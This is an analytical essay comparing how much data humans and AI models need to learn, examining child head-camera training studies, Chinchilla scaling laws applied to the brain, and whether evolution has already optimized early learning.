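Other researchers also train models on some of what children see. They usually use SAYCam, a set of recordings from three infants who wore head cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of roughly 6 and 32 months. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on video frames from one of the infants, known as S, together with transcripts of what adults were saying at the time. Training made the model's internal representation of each frame more like that of the words spoken with it and less like that of other words. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that the model learned which words went with which objects and could apply them to new examples. But the model went over the recordings repeatedly in random order, which a child can't do with its own experience. The 2026 paper addresses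 this weakness with a model that learned word meanings in a single pass through the recordings, in the order they were made.

In these experiments the model has less data than the child. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) reports 194 hours of video for S. A child is awake for roughly 8,800 hours between 6 and 30 months, so the recordings cover about 2% of S's waking hours. But the standard test covers only 26 kinds of object, in 58,000 frames from S's recordings, while a three-year-old knows hundreds of words.

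Later work has made the results more robust without making the task much harder. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data and repeat the experiment with all three children. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) added a built-in tendency to pick out objects before attaching words to them, which raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over Vong's model. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) trained more general vision models on 138 of SAYCam's 478 hours, in about 181,000 clips. Together, these results are good evidence that a fairly ordinary network can learn its first nouns from a small part of a child's experience. They provide little evidence about grammar or reasoning, where the BabyLM models do worst.

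### Whether the gap dissolves once earlier learning counts

Some comparisons between people and AI are unfair because they leave out what people learned before starting the task. Second Thoughts notes that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars had logged millions of hours, more than 10,000 times as many, and were still working up to motorways and snow. But a 16-year-old has also spent around 90,000 waking hours learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. If all those hours count as preparation for driving, the ratio falls to between 10 and 100.

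A recent argument holds that the sample-efficiency gap between people and AI models mostly disappears in a fair comparison. How fast anyone learns something new depends on what they already know, and people come to almost every task with years of learning behind them. Experiments support this part of the argument, since removing familiar cues from video games slows human players down a great deal. The fair comparison for a teenager learning to drive would then be a model that has finished its general training and meets a new task.

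Models do well on that comparison. They can pick up a pattern from material in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Branwen cites several cases where networks seem roughly as good as people or animals at learning from little data. In one experiment, language models had to translate an unfamiliar language using a single grammar book. Another compared the eyesight of chicks raised in virtual reality with that of a Transformer.

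Second Thoughts questioned in 2025 whether in-context learning was real learning, since examples in a prompt might only help a model recall something from its training. If models could truly learn from a few examples, they should be able to solve ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a rule from a couple of worked cases, and at the time they struggled. They no longer struggle with the original puzzles, on which the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). ARC-AGI-3, a newer version, puts the player in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best model scored about 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing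 context.

Developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles, so some of the models' success could come from memory. Even so, current models probably can learn new rules from a few examples. For short, self-contained tasks, the gap between models and people may be close to zero.

But this mostly moves the gap to an earlier stage of learning. The model's ability to learn from a few examples came from general training on trillions of words, and if a teenager's childhood counts as preparation, so must that training. Preschoolers can pick up new words from a handful of examples after hearing 50 million words or fewer. Language models need around 2 to 4 billion words, at least 40 times as many, before the mechanism for in-context learning appears. Byrnes argues similarly that nobody can give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience in videos, books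 and virtual worlds, add 30 hours of driving practice, and get a competent driver. If that were possible, he says, it would have been far easier than what the self-driving companies did. Part of the difficulty could be that a network with that much general knowledge would be too large for the computer in a car, but no one has shown such a system working in a data centre either.

Developers have had little need to use data efficiently, which is a better reason to expect the gap to shrink. Training on the same text up to four times improves a model nearly as much as training on an equal amount of new text, but while new text was plentiful, using it usually made more sense. Developers who run out of new text will have to get more from what they have, and much of the current waste may be easy to remove.

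### The gap under each way of counting

In the table, a negative number means that the person had more data than the model. The figures for vision run to age 12.

| What is counted | Person | AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words heard, read or used in training | 100–350 million | 11–30 trillion | 4.5–5.5 OOMs |
| Bytes, with vision measured at the optic nerve | 2.5 × 10¹³ to 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹³ to 8 × 10¹³ | −0.9 to 0.5 OOMs |
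| Tokens, with one new picture a second | 0.2 trillion | 15–40 trillion | about 2 OOMs |
| Words needed to start learning from a few examples | 50 million or fewer | 2–4 billion | at least 1.6 OOMs |
| Words needed for adult scores on BLiMP | about 50 million | more than 100 million | at least 0.3 OOMs |
| Hours of driving practice | under 100 | millions | over 4 OOMs |
| Hours of driving, plus a person's whole waking life | about 90,000 | millions | 1–2 OOMs |
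| Examples needed for a short puzzle, after general training | a few | a few | near 0 |

The 5-OOM figure in the first row is the least useful for judging how much software could improve, because it depends so much on how much text developers choose to buy. For learning from scratch, about 2 OOMs seems more defensible, though this estimate depends on a guess about how to count pictures and on the point at which one mechanism appears. The true figure could be much larger for abilities that models still lack.

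These gaps also cannot simply be added to the gap in computation, since people may need fewer words partly because they do more computation per word. A training run of the size projected earlier for 2026 would use between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP on each word of text. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for every word its owner has heard or read by adulthood, which is 40 to 200 times as much, though much of that goes to seeing, moving and everything else a brain does.

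AI systems can also use more computation to learn from less data. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, learned each of 26 Atari games from about two hours of play and beat the human benchmark on 15 of them. It learned to predict how a game would respond and used those predictions to search through possible moves, which takes a lot of computation for each second of real play. A language model that learned this way might need a hundredth of the text but just as much computation to train, which would close 2 OOMs of the gap in data and none of the 4 OOMs in computation.

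## The argument that the human brain is undertrained

Davidson and Houlden argue in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that the human brain is undertrained, meaning that it gets too little data for its size. People may learn from little data partly because their brains do so much computation on each piece of it, but this could be a poor use of computation. A far smaller network with somewhat more experience might do just as well. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a learner with a good balance between network size and data could match the brain with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less training computation. Their estimate uses a formula that researchers fitted to hundreds of real training runs, while most other items on their list of ways to improve on human learning are guesses.

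### The Chinchilla formula

With a fixed budget of computation, a developer can train a large network on a little text or a small network on a lot. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase in the budget on a larger network. For a budget ten times as large, they recommended a network 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers took this advice. By 2021 the biggest models had hundreds of billions of parameters, but most had trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

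At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The results favored doubling the training text with each doubling of model size. Kaplan's group had reached a different answer partly because they scheduled every run as if it would use the same amount of text, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

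To test the new advice, the DeepMind team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and it was trained on more than four times as much text, 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It beat Gopher and several other larger models on a wide range of tests, and its MMLU score of 67.5% was more than 7 points above Gopher's.

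Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 7, and a lower loss is better. The formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the extra loss from having a limited network, and the last is the extra loss from having limited data. The exponents α and β set how fast those two terms shrink as N and D grow.

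Training takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter to process each token and another 4 to calculate how to adjust the parameter, so the total computation, C, is about 6ND. For a given C, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. At that point, a 1% increase in size (N) would lower the loss by the same amount as a 1% increase in data (D), so trading one for the other would not lower it further.

Gopher, one of the best language models of 2021, was seriously undertrained, with about one training token per parameter. Based on constants from a later fit of the formula, a balanced model could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the computation. This roughly twofold difference is much smaller than the figure Davidson and Houlden give for the brain.

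### What later work changed

Hoffmann's team used three methods to find the best balance between model size and training data. All three favored growing the two at roughly equal rates, but the formula's constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other methods supported 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for about 240 of the runs from the dots' positions and colors in a published figure, then refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the DeepMind team confirmed, and that rounding the constants for publication had made the predictions worse. Their fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, but the uncertainty grows with scale. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, their fit is consistent with anything between 4 and 40.

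*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also concludes that the guidance is robust. So a ratio of around 20 training tokens per parameter has held up well for ordinary Transformers trained on ordinary text.

The best ratio of training data to parameters depends on the training method. Diffusion language models fill in many parts of a text over several steps instead of writing one token after another. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recommends giving them 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule would, with a correspondingly smaller model, which works out to about 100 to 900 tokens per parameter. Higher-quality text can lower the ratio, according to work on the DeepSeek models cited by Besiroglu and colleagues. If text quality and training method can both shift the ratio for language models, there is no obvious reason for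 a brain to share it.

The formula is also better at choosing a balance than at predicting the loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula matches Hoffmann's runs well when fitted to all of them, but predicts larger runs less accurately the further they are from the runs used for fitting. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which the effects of size and data interact, whereas Chinchilla's formula adds them. On one large set of training runs, the new law's error was about a third of Chinchilla's when extrapolating to other model sizes and less than half of Chinchilla's when extrapolating to other amounts of data. The two laws were about equally accurate on the farthest extrapolations.

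Developers no longer aim for 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the compute needed to run the finished model. The right amount of data therefore depends on which resources one is trying to save, and this matters a good deal for the brain.

### The calculation for a brain

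Davidson and Houlden treat each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses as one parameter. They count one data point per second over 30 years, or about 10⁹ in total. That is one data point per 100,000 synapses, while Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter. At one data point a second, a person would have to learn for about 60 million years to reach Chinchilla's ratio.

The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Putting in the brain's numbers gives:

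- loss from limited size: 482.01/(10¹⁴)^0.3478 = 0.0065
- loss from limited data: 2085.43/(10⁹)^0.3658 = 1.064
- total predicted loss: 1.817 + 0.0065 + 1.064 = 2.888

Nearly all the brain's avoidable loss comes from the shortage of data. In the model that reaches the same loss of 2.888 with the least computation, the balance condition splits the avoidable loss almost evenly, with 0.549 from limited size and 0.522 from limited data. That model has N = 290 million parameters and D = 7 billion tokens, so training it takes 6ND = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For the brain, 6ND is 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is close to the 10²⁴ FLOP estimated earlier for a human lifetime and about 49,000 times (4.7 OOMs) as much as the balanced model takes. The brain has 340,000 times as many synapses as the balanced model has parameters, but the model needs seven times as much data.

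The answer hardly depends on which published constants we use. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives another set, fitted to a different collection of web text.

| Constants | Parameters in the matching model | Tokens | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded for publication | 0.25 billion | 8.4 billion | 4.7 OOMs |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 0.35 billion | 8.3 billion | 4.5 OOMs |
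| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.36 billion | 7.0 billion | 4.6 OOMs |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.29 billion | 7.0 billion | 4.7 OOMs |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with five unusual runs included | 0.22 billion | 6.3 billion | 4.9 OOMs |

Davidson and Houlden first read a saving of more than 5 OOMs off a chart from the Chinchilla paper. Tamay Besiroglu then wrote code to calculate it properly and got 4.5 OOMs, which matches the second row.

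### Why the result is hard to believe

The arithmetic is right, but it equates a human brain with a language model about a fifth the size of GPT-2. A single RTX 4090 gaming card running at its rated speed could train that model in less than two days. If such a model were as capable as a human expert, developers would have had expert-level AI years ago.

The comparison looks even worse if we hold the computation fixed. Using the brain's 6 × 10²³ FLOP as the formula recommends would mean training a network with 74 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion data points. This is almost exactly Chinchilla, because the brain's compute budget is nearly the same as Gopher's. By the formula, a human brain that wasted no computation would therefore be about as capable as Chinchilla, but Chinchilla was a 2022 language model that could not do an expert's job.

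That upward gain is worth about 4.6 OOMs of effective compute if we compare Chinchilla with ever larger brains that keep the human ratio of data to synapses. Treating a downward gain as an upward one therefore changes Davidson and Houlden's number very little. But if the larger brains still had only 30 years to learn, their predicted loss would stay above Chinchilla's however many synapses they had.

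The ranking might be fair as a ranking of how well learners predict the next token of a text. Branwen notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even GPT-2 seems to be better than people at this task, so people may well belong beside a small language model on it. However, this means that two learners can have the same loss and very different abilities. The saving of 4.7 OOMs would then measure how little compute a Transformer needs to match people at predicting text, which is not what Davidson and Houlden need to know.

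The brain is also far outside the range of the experiments. It has about 6,000 times as many synapses as Hoffmann's largest test model had parameters, and by this count it learns from a fifth as much data as the smallest training set contained. Even within the experiments, the formula did badly when data were very scarce relative to network size. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter out of their main fit because their losses were so high, in some cases 70% above those of runs with similar budgets. Nobody knows why. If the pattern continued, a Transformer with the brain's proportions would do even worse than the formula predicts, and rebalancing it would save more. But real brains work well with a ratio 40,000 times lower than that cutoff, so they do not seem to have whatever problem affected those runs.

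Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that brains might follow a completely different scaling law, and their estimate allows anything from a 10-fold to a 100,000-fold gain from this source. Their more general point, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that human lives are short, and someone who could go on learning for a thousand years without ageing would presumably become more capable. AI developers can get around this limit by letting many copies of a system gather experience at once, but it is less clear how much computation this would save.

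### How the answer changes with the data

One data point per second is a convenient assumption that no measurement supports. Counting the words a person hears would give a lower rate, and counting the contents of a picture would give a much higher one. People may also learn more from each data point than a language model does. If a brain learns as much from one example as a Transformer learns from a hundred, its 10⁹ data points count as 10¹¹ in the formula.

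The table shows how the saving changes, using the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. The third column assumes that every data point passes through every synapse. It also applies if the brain still has 10⁹ data points but learns more from each. The last column holds the brain's total computation at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so when there are more than 10⁹ data points, each can use only some of the synapses.

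| Data points | How one might get this number | Saving if each point uses every synapse | Saving if total computation is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10⁸ | Words a college-aged person has met | 5.2 OOMs | 5.6 OOMs |
| 10⁹ | One a second for 30 years | 4.7 OOMs | 4.7 OOMs |
| 10¹⁰ | Ten a second | 3.7 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs |
| 10¹¹ | A hundred a second | 2.7 OOMs | 0.7 OOMs |
| 2 × 10¹¹ | One new picture a second to age 12 | 2.4 OOMs | 0.1 OOMs |
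| 10¹² | A thousand a second | 1.7 OOMs | −1.3 OOMs |

A negative number means that the brain would already be more efficient than the best-balanced Transformer.

The last column is probably closer to how brains work. Passing one data point through all 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second the brain could handle fewer than two data points a second. If a glimpse of a room counts as several hundred tokens, each token can involve only a small fraction of the brain. Some AI models similarly save computation by sending each token through only part of the network. In that case, there is almost nothing left to save under the generous count of one new picture a second.

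Human data efficiency also weakens the argument, because the more people learn from each example, the less undertrained they are. The gap in data for learning from scratch was estimated in the previous section at about 2 OOMs, with a lot of uncertainty. If people learn a hundred times as much from each example as AI does, the saving drops from 4.7 to 2.7 OOMs. If they learn 100,000 times as much, as the raw ratio of words would suggest, it drops to about 0.3 OOMs. Anyone who thinks humans are far more sample-efficient than AI should expect a smaller gain from giving a human-like learner more data.

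Assuming more parameters per synapse increases the estimated saving, but only because 6ND then gives a higher figure for the brain's computation. The predicted loss barely changes, since it depends almost entirely on the data. Replacing 10¹⁴ with 10¹³ or 10¹⁵ in the formula changes the saving to 3.7 or 5.7 OOMs. Branwen mentions neuroscience results that some people read as showing that a synapse is equivalent to thousands of parameters, which would raise the saving to more than 7 OOMs. If we instead use Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation, a lifetime uses 10²⁴ FLOP and the saving is 4.9 OOMs, regardless of the number of parameters per synapse.

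It is also a mistake to add the low ends of the ranges for the two gaps in the Forethought estimate, because uncertainty about the brain's computation cancels out in the sum. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second instead of 10¹⁵, the gap between human learning and ASARA's 10²⁸ FLOP shrinks by 2 OOMs. The saving from undertraining grows by the same 2 OOMs, because the matching small model still takes 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The sum is always 8.9 OOMs, the distance between the ASARA run and the small model.

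A range of roughly 0 to 3 orders of magnitude seems easier to defend than 4 to 5. The upper end assumes people learn somewhat more from each example than language models do, and the lower end assumes they take in more than one data point per second. Even this range assumes that Chinchilla's exponents apply to brains, which nobody has tested.

### Why evolution might build a large brain for little data

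When the Chinchilla paper came out, people discussing it online suggested an evolutionary reason to expect undertrained brains. For a neural network, doubling the parameters adds as much training computation as doubling the data. For an animal, a brain twice as large needs more energy, but a childhood twice as long makes it more likely to die before it reproduces. If extra learning time reduces reproductive success more than extra brain size does, natural selection should produce brains that are larger, for the data they receive, than they would be under Chinchilla's rule.

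This is a good argument for the direction of the difference, but it cannot explain the size. In the formula, a 1% increase in the brain's data lowers the predicted loss about 170 times as much as a 1% increase in its synapses. The human design would be the best only if the extra data also took 170 times as many resources as the extra synapses. If it took 10 times as many, the best brain for 10⁹ data points would have about 28 billion synapses, about 1/3,600 as many as people have. It is hard to see how a 1% longer childhood could take 170 times as many resources as a 1% larger brain, given that the brain uses about 20 watts throughout a person's life.

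The evolutionary burdens of a bigger brain and a longer childhood may not be separate. *Mammalian brain development and our grandmothering life history* (Hawkes and Finlay, 2018) reports that adult brain size in mammals depends closely on how long the brain takes to develop, so evolution could not simply have produced a bigger brain while keeping childhood the same length. This brings the two burdens closer together and makes a ratio of 170 even less likely.

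The formula also implies that most of the brain's synapses are nearly useless, since removing 99% of them would raise the predicted loss by less than 1%. People do lose synapses between childhood and adulthood, yet about 10¹⁴ remain. If a hundredth of them would do almost as well, we would expect natural selection to have removed many more to save energy. It is just as hard to explain why our ancestors' brains grew. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third of the size of a human's, and tripling the synapses to 10¹⁴ would lower the predicted loss by only 0.1%.

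Some evidence suggests that the brain has spare capacity. Branwen points out that people can lose a large part of the brain early in life and still develop fairly well, as with children who have had one hemisphere removed. Brain volume is correlated with intelligence among people, but only weakly for something that is supposed to provide the brain's computing power. He also finds it odd that GPT-3 could do as much as it did with about a thousandth as many parameters as a brain has synapses.

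This evidence is consistent with the brain having several times more capacity than everyday tasks require. It doesn't show that one could remove 99% of the synapses, let alone all but 290 million of them. Capacity that seems unnecessary in an adult may have been useful while the person was learning.

### Large networks when data are scarce

"Undertrained" sounds like a fault because the Chinchilla paper was about how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation. An animal has a fixed amount of experience instead. As Branwen notes, a larger network generally lowers its loss more for each data point it processes. Developers avoid the largest possible networks because a smaller one can process much more data with the same computation and eventually overtake them. A child can't get data faster by having a smaller brain, so it makes sense to use a network that learns as much as possible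 from each data point, even if that takes a lot of computation.

Chinchilla's formula allows only a modest benefit from this. Even a model with unlimited parameters would need about a seventh of the data that a compute-optimal model needs to reach the same loss. The formula adds the effects of size and data, so a larger network starts from a lower loss but gains no more from an extra token than a small one does. *Skaling* uses laws that let size and data interact, which can give large networks more benefit from each token. Its better predictions are a reason to doubt the sevenfold limit, but they come from networks with nothing like the brain's proportions.

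A more direct approach is to hold the amount of data fixed and make the network larger. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) does this with 200 million tokens, an amount that Chinchilla's rule would match with a model of only about 10 million parameters. The usual methods, making the model bigger and repeating the text more times, eventually worsened the results because the model overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training text that did not help with new text.

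The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step, making details harder to memorize. With weight decay about 30 times as strong as usual, the loss kept falling as the models grew. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered it further. In the limit of many very large models, the best combination would match the standard method while using about a fifth of the data.

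So when data are limited, a network far too large by Chinchilla's standard can still be a good choice, provided that something stops it from memorizing. Brains may have an equivalent of weight decay. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has proposed that synapses grow stronger as we learn during the day and that sleep weakens them all.

But a fivefold saving in data is much smaller than the human advantage, even on the cautious estimate of 2 OOMs. Either much larger networks would save more, or people have some other advantage. The experiments used very little text by modern standards, but their fitted trends suggest that the benefit continues with more text.

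Another result from the same work suggests where AI could improve on the brain. The researchers distilled a group of models into a single model an eighth of the size, which kept 83% of the benefit of combining them. The network that learns can therefore be much larger than the network that later does the work. A person has to use the same brain for both and feed it for life, but an AI developer could train a very large system on scarce data and then run a small copy. That would be a software gain over the brain, but mostly in runtime efficiency, and it would not cut the computation used for learning by 4 or 5 OOMs.

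### Branwen's oversized networks

Branwen goes further and suggests that the brain's size may be the reason people generalize so well. He proposes that the brain is an extremely oversized network that learns from a small, varied and heavily filtered set of experiences, making large adjustments at each step. These adjustments would stop it from settling on the first solution that fits the data, which usually relies heavily on memorizing. It would perform badly for much of its training, then move to a simpler solution that works on new cases. Researchers have seen a similar change, known as grokking, in small networks that memorize their training examples, seem to stop improving, and much later start getting new examples right.

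He thinks this could explain several odd facts. People remember very little of what they read, while language models can often repeat whole passages. Adults forget most of their early childhood, and children seem to develop in spurts. Savants with extraordinary memories often have difficulty with abstract ideas, as one would expect if memorizing got in the way of generalizing. Human vision is also much harder to fool than an image model, which can mistake one object for another after tiny changes to a picture.

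If he is right, the network calculated from Chinchilla's formula would lack the large number of parameters that makes human learning work. With 290 million parameters, it might match the brain's loss but have none of its ability to generalize. AI developers would do better to build networks with many more parameters and train them for fewer steps. This would make the networks more capable rather than cheaper to train.

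Branwen himself rates the proposal "unlikely", and most of his evidence consists of facts it could explain, not predictions that have been confirmed. One puzzle he raises also counts against it. Large networks are supposed to learn more from each example, yet intelligent animals with large brains, such as primates, whales, elephants and some birds, tend to have long childhoods. The slow growth that Hawkes and Finlay describe could account for part of this, since an animal may have to wait for its brain to mature whether or not it needs more data. But it does not explain why people need so many years of learning if their brains learn so much from each example.

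Branwen suggests testing the proposal by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, with learning rates that repeatedly rise and fall, and then evaluating them on arithmetic, small images and examples designed to fool them. If these models generalized much better than compute-optimal models trained with the same compute, it would be hard to keep treating the brain's size as waste. If they did worse, the case for a large saving would be stronger, though the brain might still have some way of using its synapses that a Transformer lacks.

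## Whether evolution already tuned early learning

Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve how young animals learn. It may have done this so well that no software could do much better at what a child learns first. If so, Forethought's estimate is too high, because it applies the same large improvements to everything a person learns from birth.

### An argument on LessWrong

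Forethought gave reasons to think that software could learn much better than people. It said that the brain is undertrained, that people spend only a small part of their time on focused academic study, and that their learning material could be better. It also expects that the brain's algorithms could be improved, because people vary a lot in ability and evolution is "a blind search process".

When Davidson and colleagues shared *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* on LessWrong, one reader agreed with most of it but found 13 orders of magnitude of software improvement implausible. The reader expected people to spend at least a tenth of their first decade building a world model, a general understanding of how objects, people and events behave. The reader argued that evolution has heavily optimized at least the first couple of years of this learning, so even a large improvement in schooling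 would hardly change the total amount of learning a person needs.

Davidson agreed that 13 OOMs sounded like a lot, but said that he and his colleagues easily got more than 8 when they roughly estimated the possible improvements on the brain. He asked whether the reader would accept that learning from age five or six could become OOMs more efficient, but deny this for the early years. He added that the objection did not address undertraining.

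Someone else replied that humans are not in evolutionary equilibrium, the state in which selection has already made every change that would help. This person thought some improvements probably remain for engineers to find, which made 13 orders of magnitude plausible, though very uncertain. The objector then narrowed the claim, writing that learning in the first year or two is mostly in equilibrium but learning around age ten is presumably far from it.

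The remaining disagreements were about how close learning in the early years is to the best possible, and how much those years matter. The objector thought more of the valuable learning happens before age two than the others did. The second commenter would have picked ages 2 to 7 and 13 to 25.

### What evolution could have supplied

"Evolution optimized early learning" can mean several things. The genome might contain knowledge, so that newborns already know some of what they would otherwise have to learn. Evolution might instead have found a good learning rule (the way synapses change with experience), along with good basic wiring for the brain and a good set of things for infants to find rewarding. Or it might have arranged for children to learn things in a good order and at the right ages.

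Innate knowledge saves only the learning that it replaces. A learning rule works at every age, so if evolution had perfected it, there would be little room to improve it at age ten either. A good order of learning would help mainly at the start, but it would also be the easiest of the three for an AI developer to copy.

### How much knowledge fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which can hold 2 bits, for a total of 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. Specifying which of 10¹¹ neurons a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring diagram for 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold. Even one bit per synapse would take about 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

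The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He still argued that most animal behaviour comes from wiring present at birth. A foal, for example, can walk within hours, and a spider hunts without being taught. Since the genome has no room for a list of connections, it must hold compact rules for building circuits.

Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether such rules could work in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They gave each artificial neuron a short label and trained a small network, which stood in for the genome, to predict the strength of each connection in a larger network from the labels of the two neurons it joined. The small network held several orders of magnitude less information than the large network's connections, yet the large network could start out performing almost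 as well as a fully trained one. On harder problems, this starting point also helped the large network learn new tasks.

The experiment shows that a small genome can supply useful abilities. But the researchers used tasks that stayed the same from one "generation" to the next, and much of what a person knows changes between generations. For example, no wiring rule could give a newborn the vocabulary of Norwegian or the layout of its parents' house.

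For comparison, the whole human genome can hold about as much information as a language model with 400 million parameters stored at 16 bits each, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. The part that differs from the chimpanzee genome is far smaller. About 35 million single letters differ, which is 9 megabytes of information. Inserted and deleted stretches of DNA add a few times as much, but most of the differences probably have no effect on learning.

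### What experiments say about starting knowledge

Newborn chicks are useful for testing innate knowledge because researchers can control everything the birds see from the moment they hatch. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers that showed only one object, then tested whether the birds recognized it from new angles. They also built virtual copies of the chambers in a video game engine, recorded what a chick would see while moving around, and trained vision Transformers on those images. The Transformers solved the same recognition tasks as the chicks.

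These networks had no innate knowledge of objects, but the researchers did give them one helpful assumption, that images close together in time probably show the same thing. This assumption takes very little code, and presumably very little of a genome. For this one skill, a generic learner with a simple hint matched an animal whose visual system had evolved over hundreds of millions of years. The comparison covered only data, not how much computation each learner used. The researchers also had to train a simple classifier to read the answers out of the Transformers, while the chicks had to act on what they recognized.

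Experiments with adults show how much prior knowledge can help. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues built a simple platform game with ladders, enemies and a goal, then disguised different parts of it. People finished the normal version in about 2 minutes, but took more than 20 when the disguises removed most of the visual cues. Hiding what objects were, for example by replacing a ladder with a plain block of colour, slowed players much less than hiding which parts of the screen were objects.

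The researchers noticed that the knowledge players missed most was the kind that infants acquire earliest. Infants seem to have some notion of objects by about two months, but learn what particular things are called and used for much later. This supports the objector's view that the early years matter a lot, but it doesn't show that early knowledge is innate, since an adult player has also had decades to learn about objects. Byrnes makes this point about the word "prior", which means whatever a learner expects before seeing the next piece of data. A baby's prior on its eleventh day includes everything it learned in the first ten, though some writers use the word as if it meant genetic information.

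Removing most of the useful cues made people about ten times slower (1 OOM). Some of that slowdown may have come from the disguises misleading players, not just from the loss of helpful cues. This is only one short game, but the result is no evidence that prior knowledge alone could account for 4 or 5 OOMs.

### Whether evolution perfected the learning rule

Byrnes thinks that evolution supplied the cortex with hardly any knowledge. In his view, about 96% of the brain's volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, learns from scratch. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which make up most of the rest, contain innate reactions and produce the signals from which the rest of the brain learns what is good or bad. He thinks evolution mainly supplied the learning algorithm, the layout of the network, the settings for how fast each region learns at each age, and above all the reward signals.

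Experiments on ferrets partly support this view. In work published in 2000, Mriganka Sur's laboratory redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use that part of the brain to see. The map of which cells responded to which angles was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex, which suggests that the visual cortex has some specialized structure.

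Many neuroscientists reject Byrnes's view of the cortex. One who debated him online suspected that the cortex learns by some version of gradient descent, the basic method AI developers use to adjust a network's parameters, and that evolution helped mostly by giving it a very good starting point. He doubted that a better learning rule would improve performance by more than a few percentage points.

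If the critic is right, AI developers already have something close to the brain's learning rule and don't need the new algorithm Byrnes has in mind, but their networks begin from a much worse starting point. The chick experiment is some evidence against the critic, since the Transformers had no special starting point and did as well as the birds. But object recognition may be unusually easy to learn from scratch.

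Neither position shows that the brain's learning rule is close to optimal. Evolution had to build it from cells that send signals slowly and cannot easily pass detailed information about errors backwards through the network. The critic described the brain's learning as a collection of tricks that evolution found to get around this problem. An algorithm that works well within the limits of neurons may not be the best one for chips, which don't have those limits.

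### Learning in the right order

Before a young mammal's eyes open, waves of activity sweep across its retina without any light. In 2021, Xinxin Ge and colleagues reported in *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow* that in mice these waves often move the same way the visual scene will when the animal later walks forward. When they disrupted the pattern, neurons that detect the direction of motion developed less well. So the brain seems to produce its own training data before the eyes can provide any.

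Byrnes's critic, who did research on these waves of activity, thought they might be better than real images for early training, because evolution could have shaped them for that purpose and they change from coarse to detailed as the animal develops. He thought this could help explain why AI models need so much more training than people do. Byrnes considered the waves a neat trick that might speed up development by a few days. They carry little information compared with what an adult brain contains, and newborns still have to learn about objects and language from real experience.

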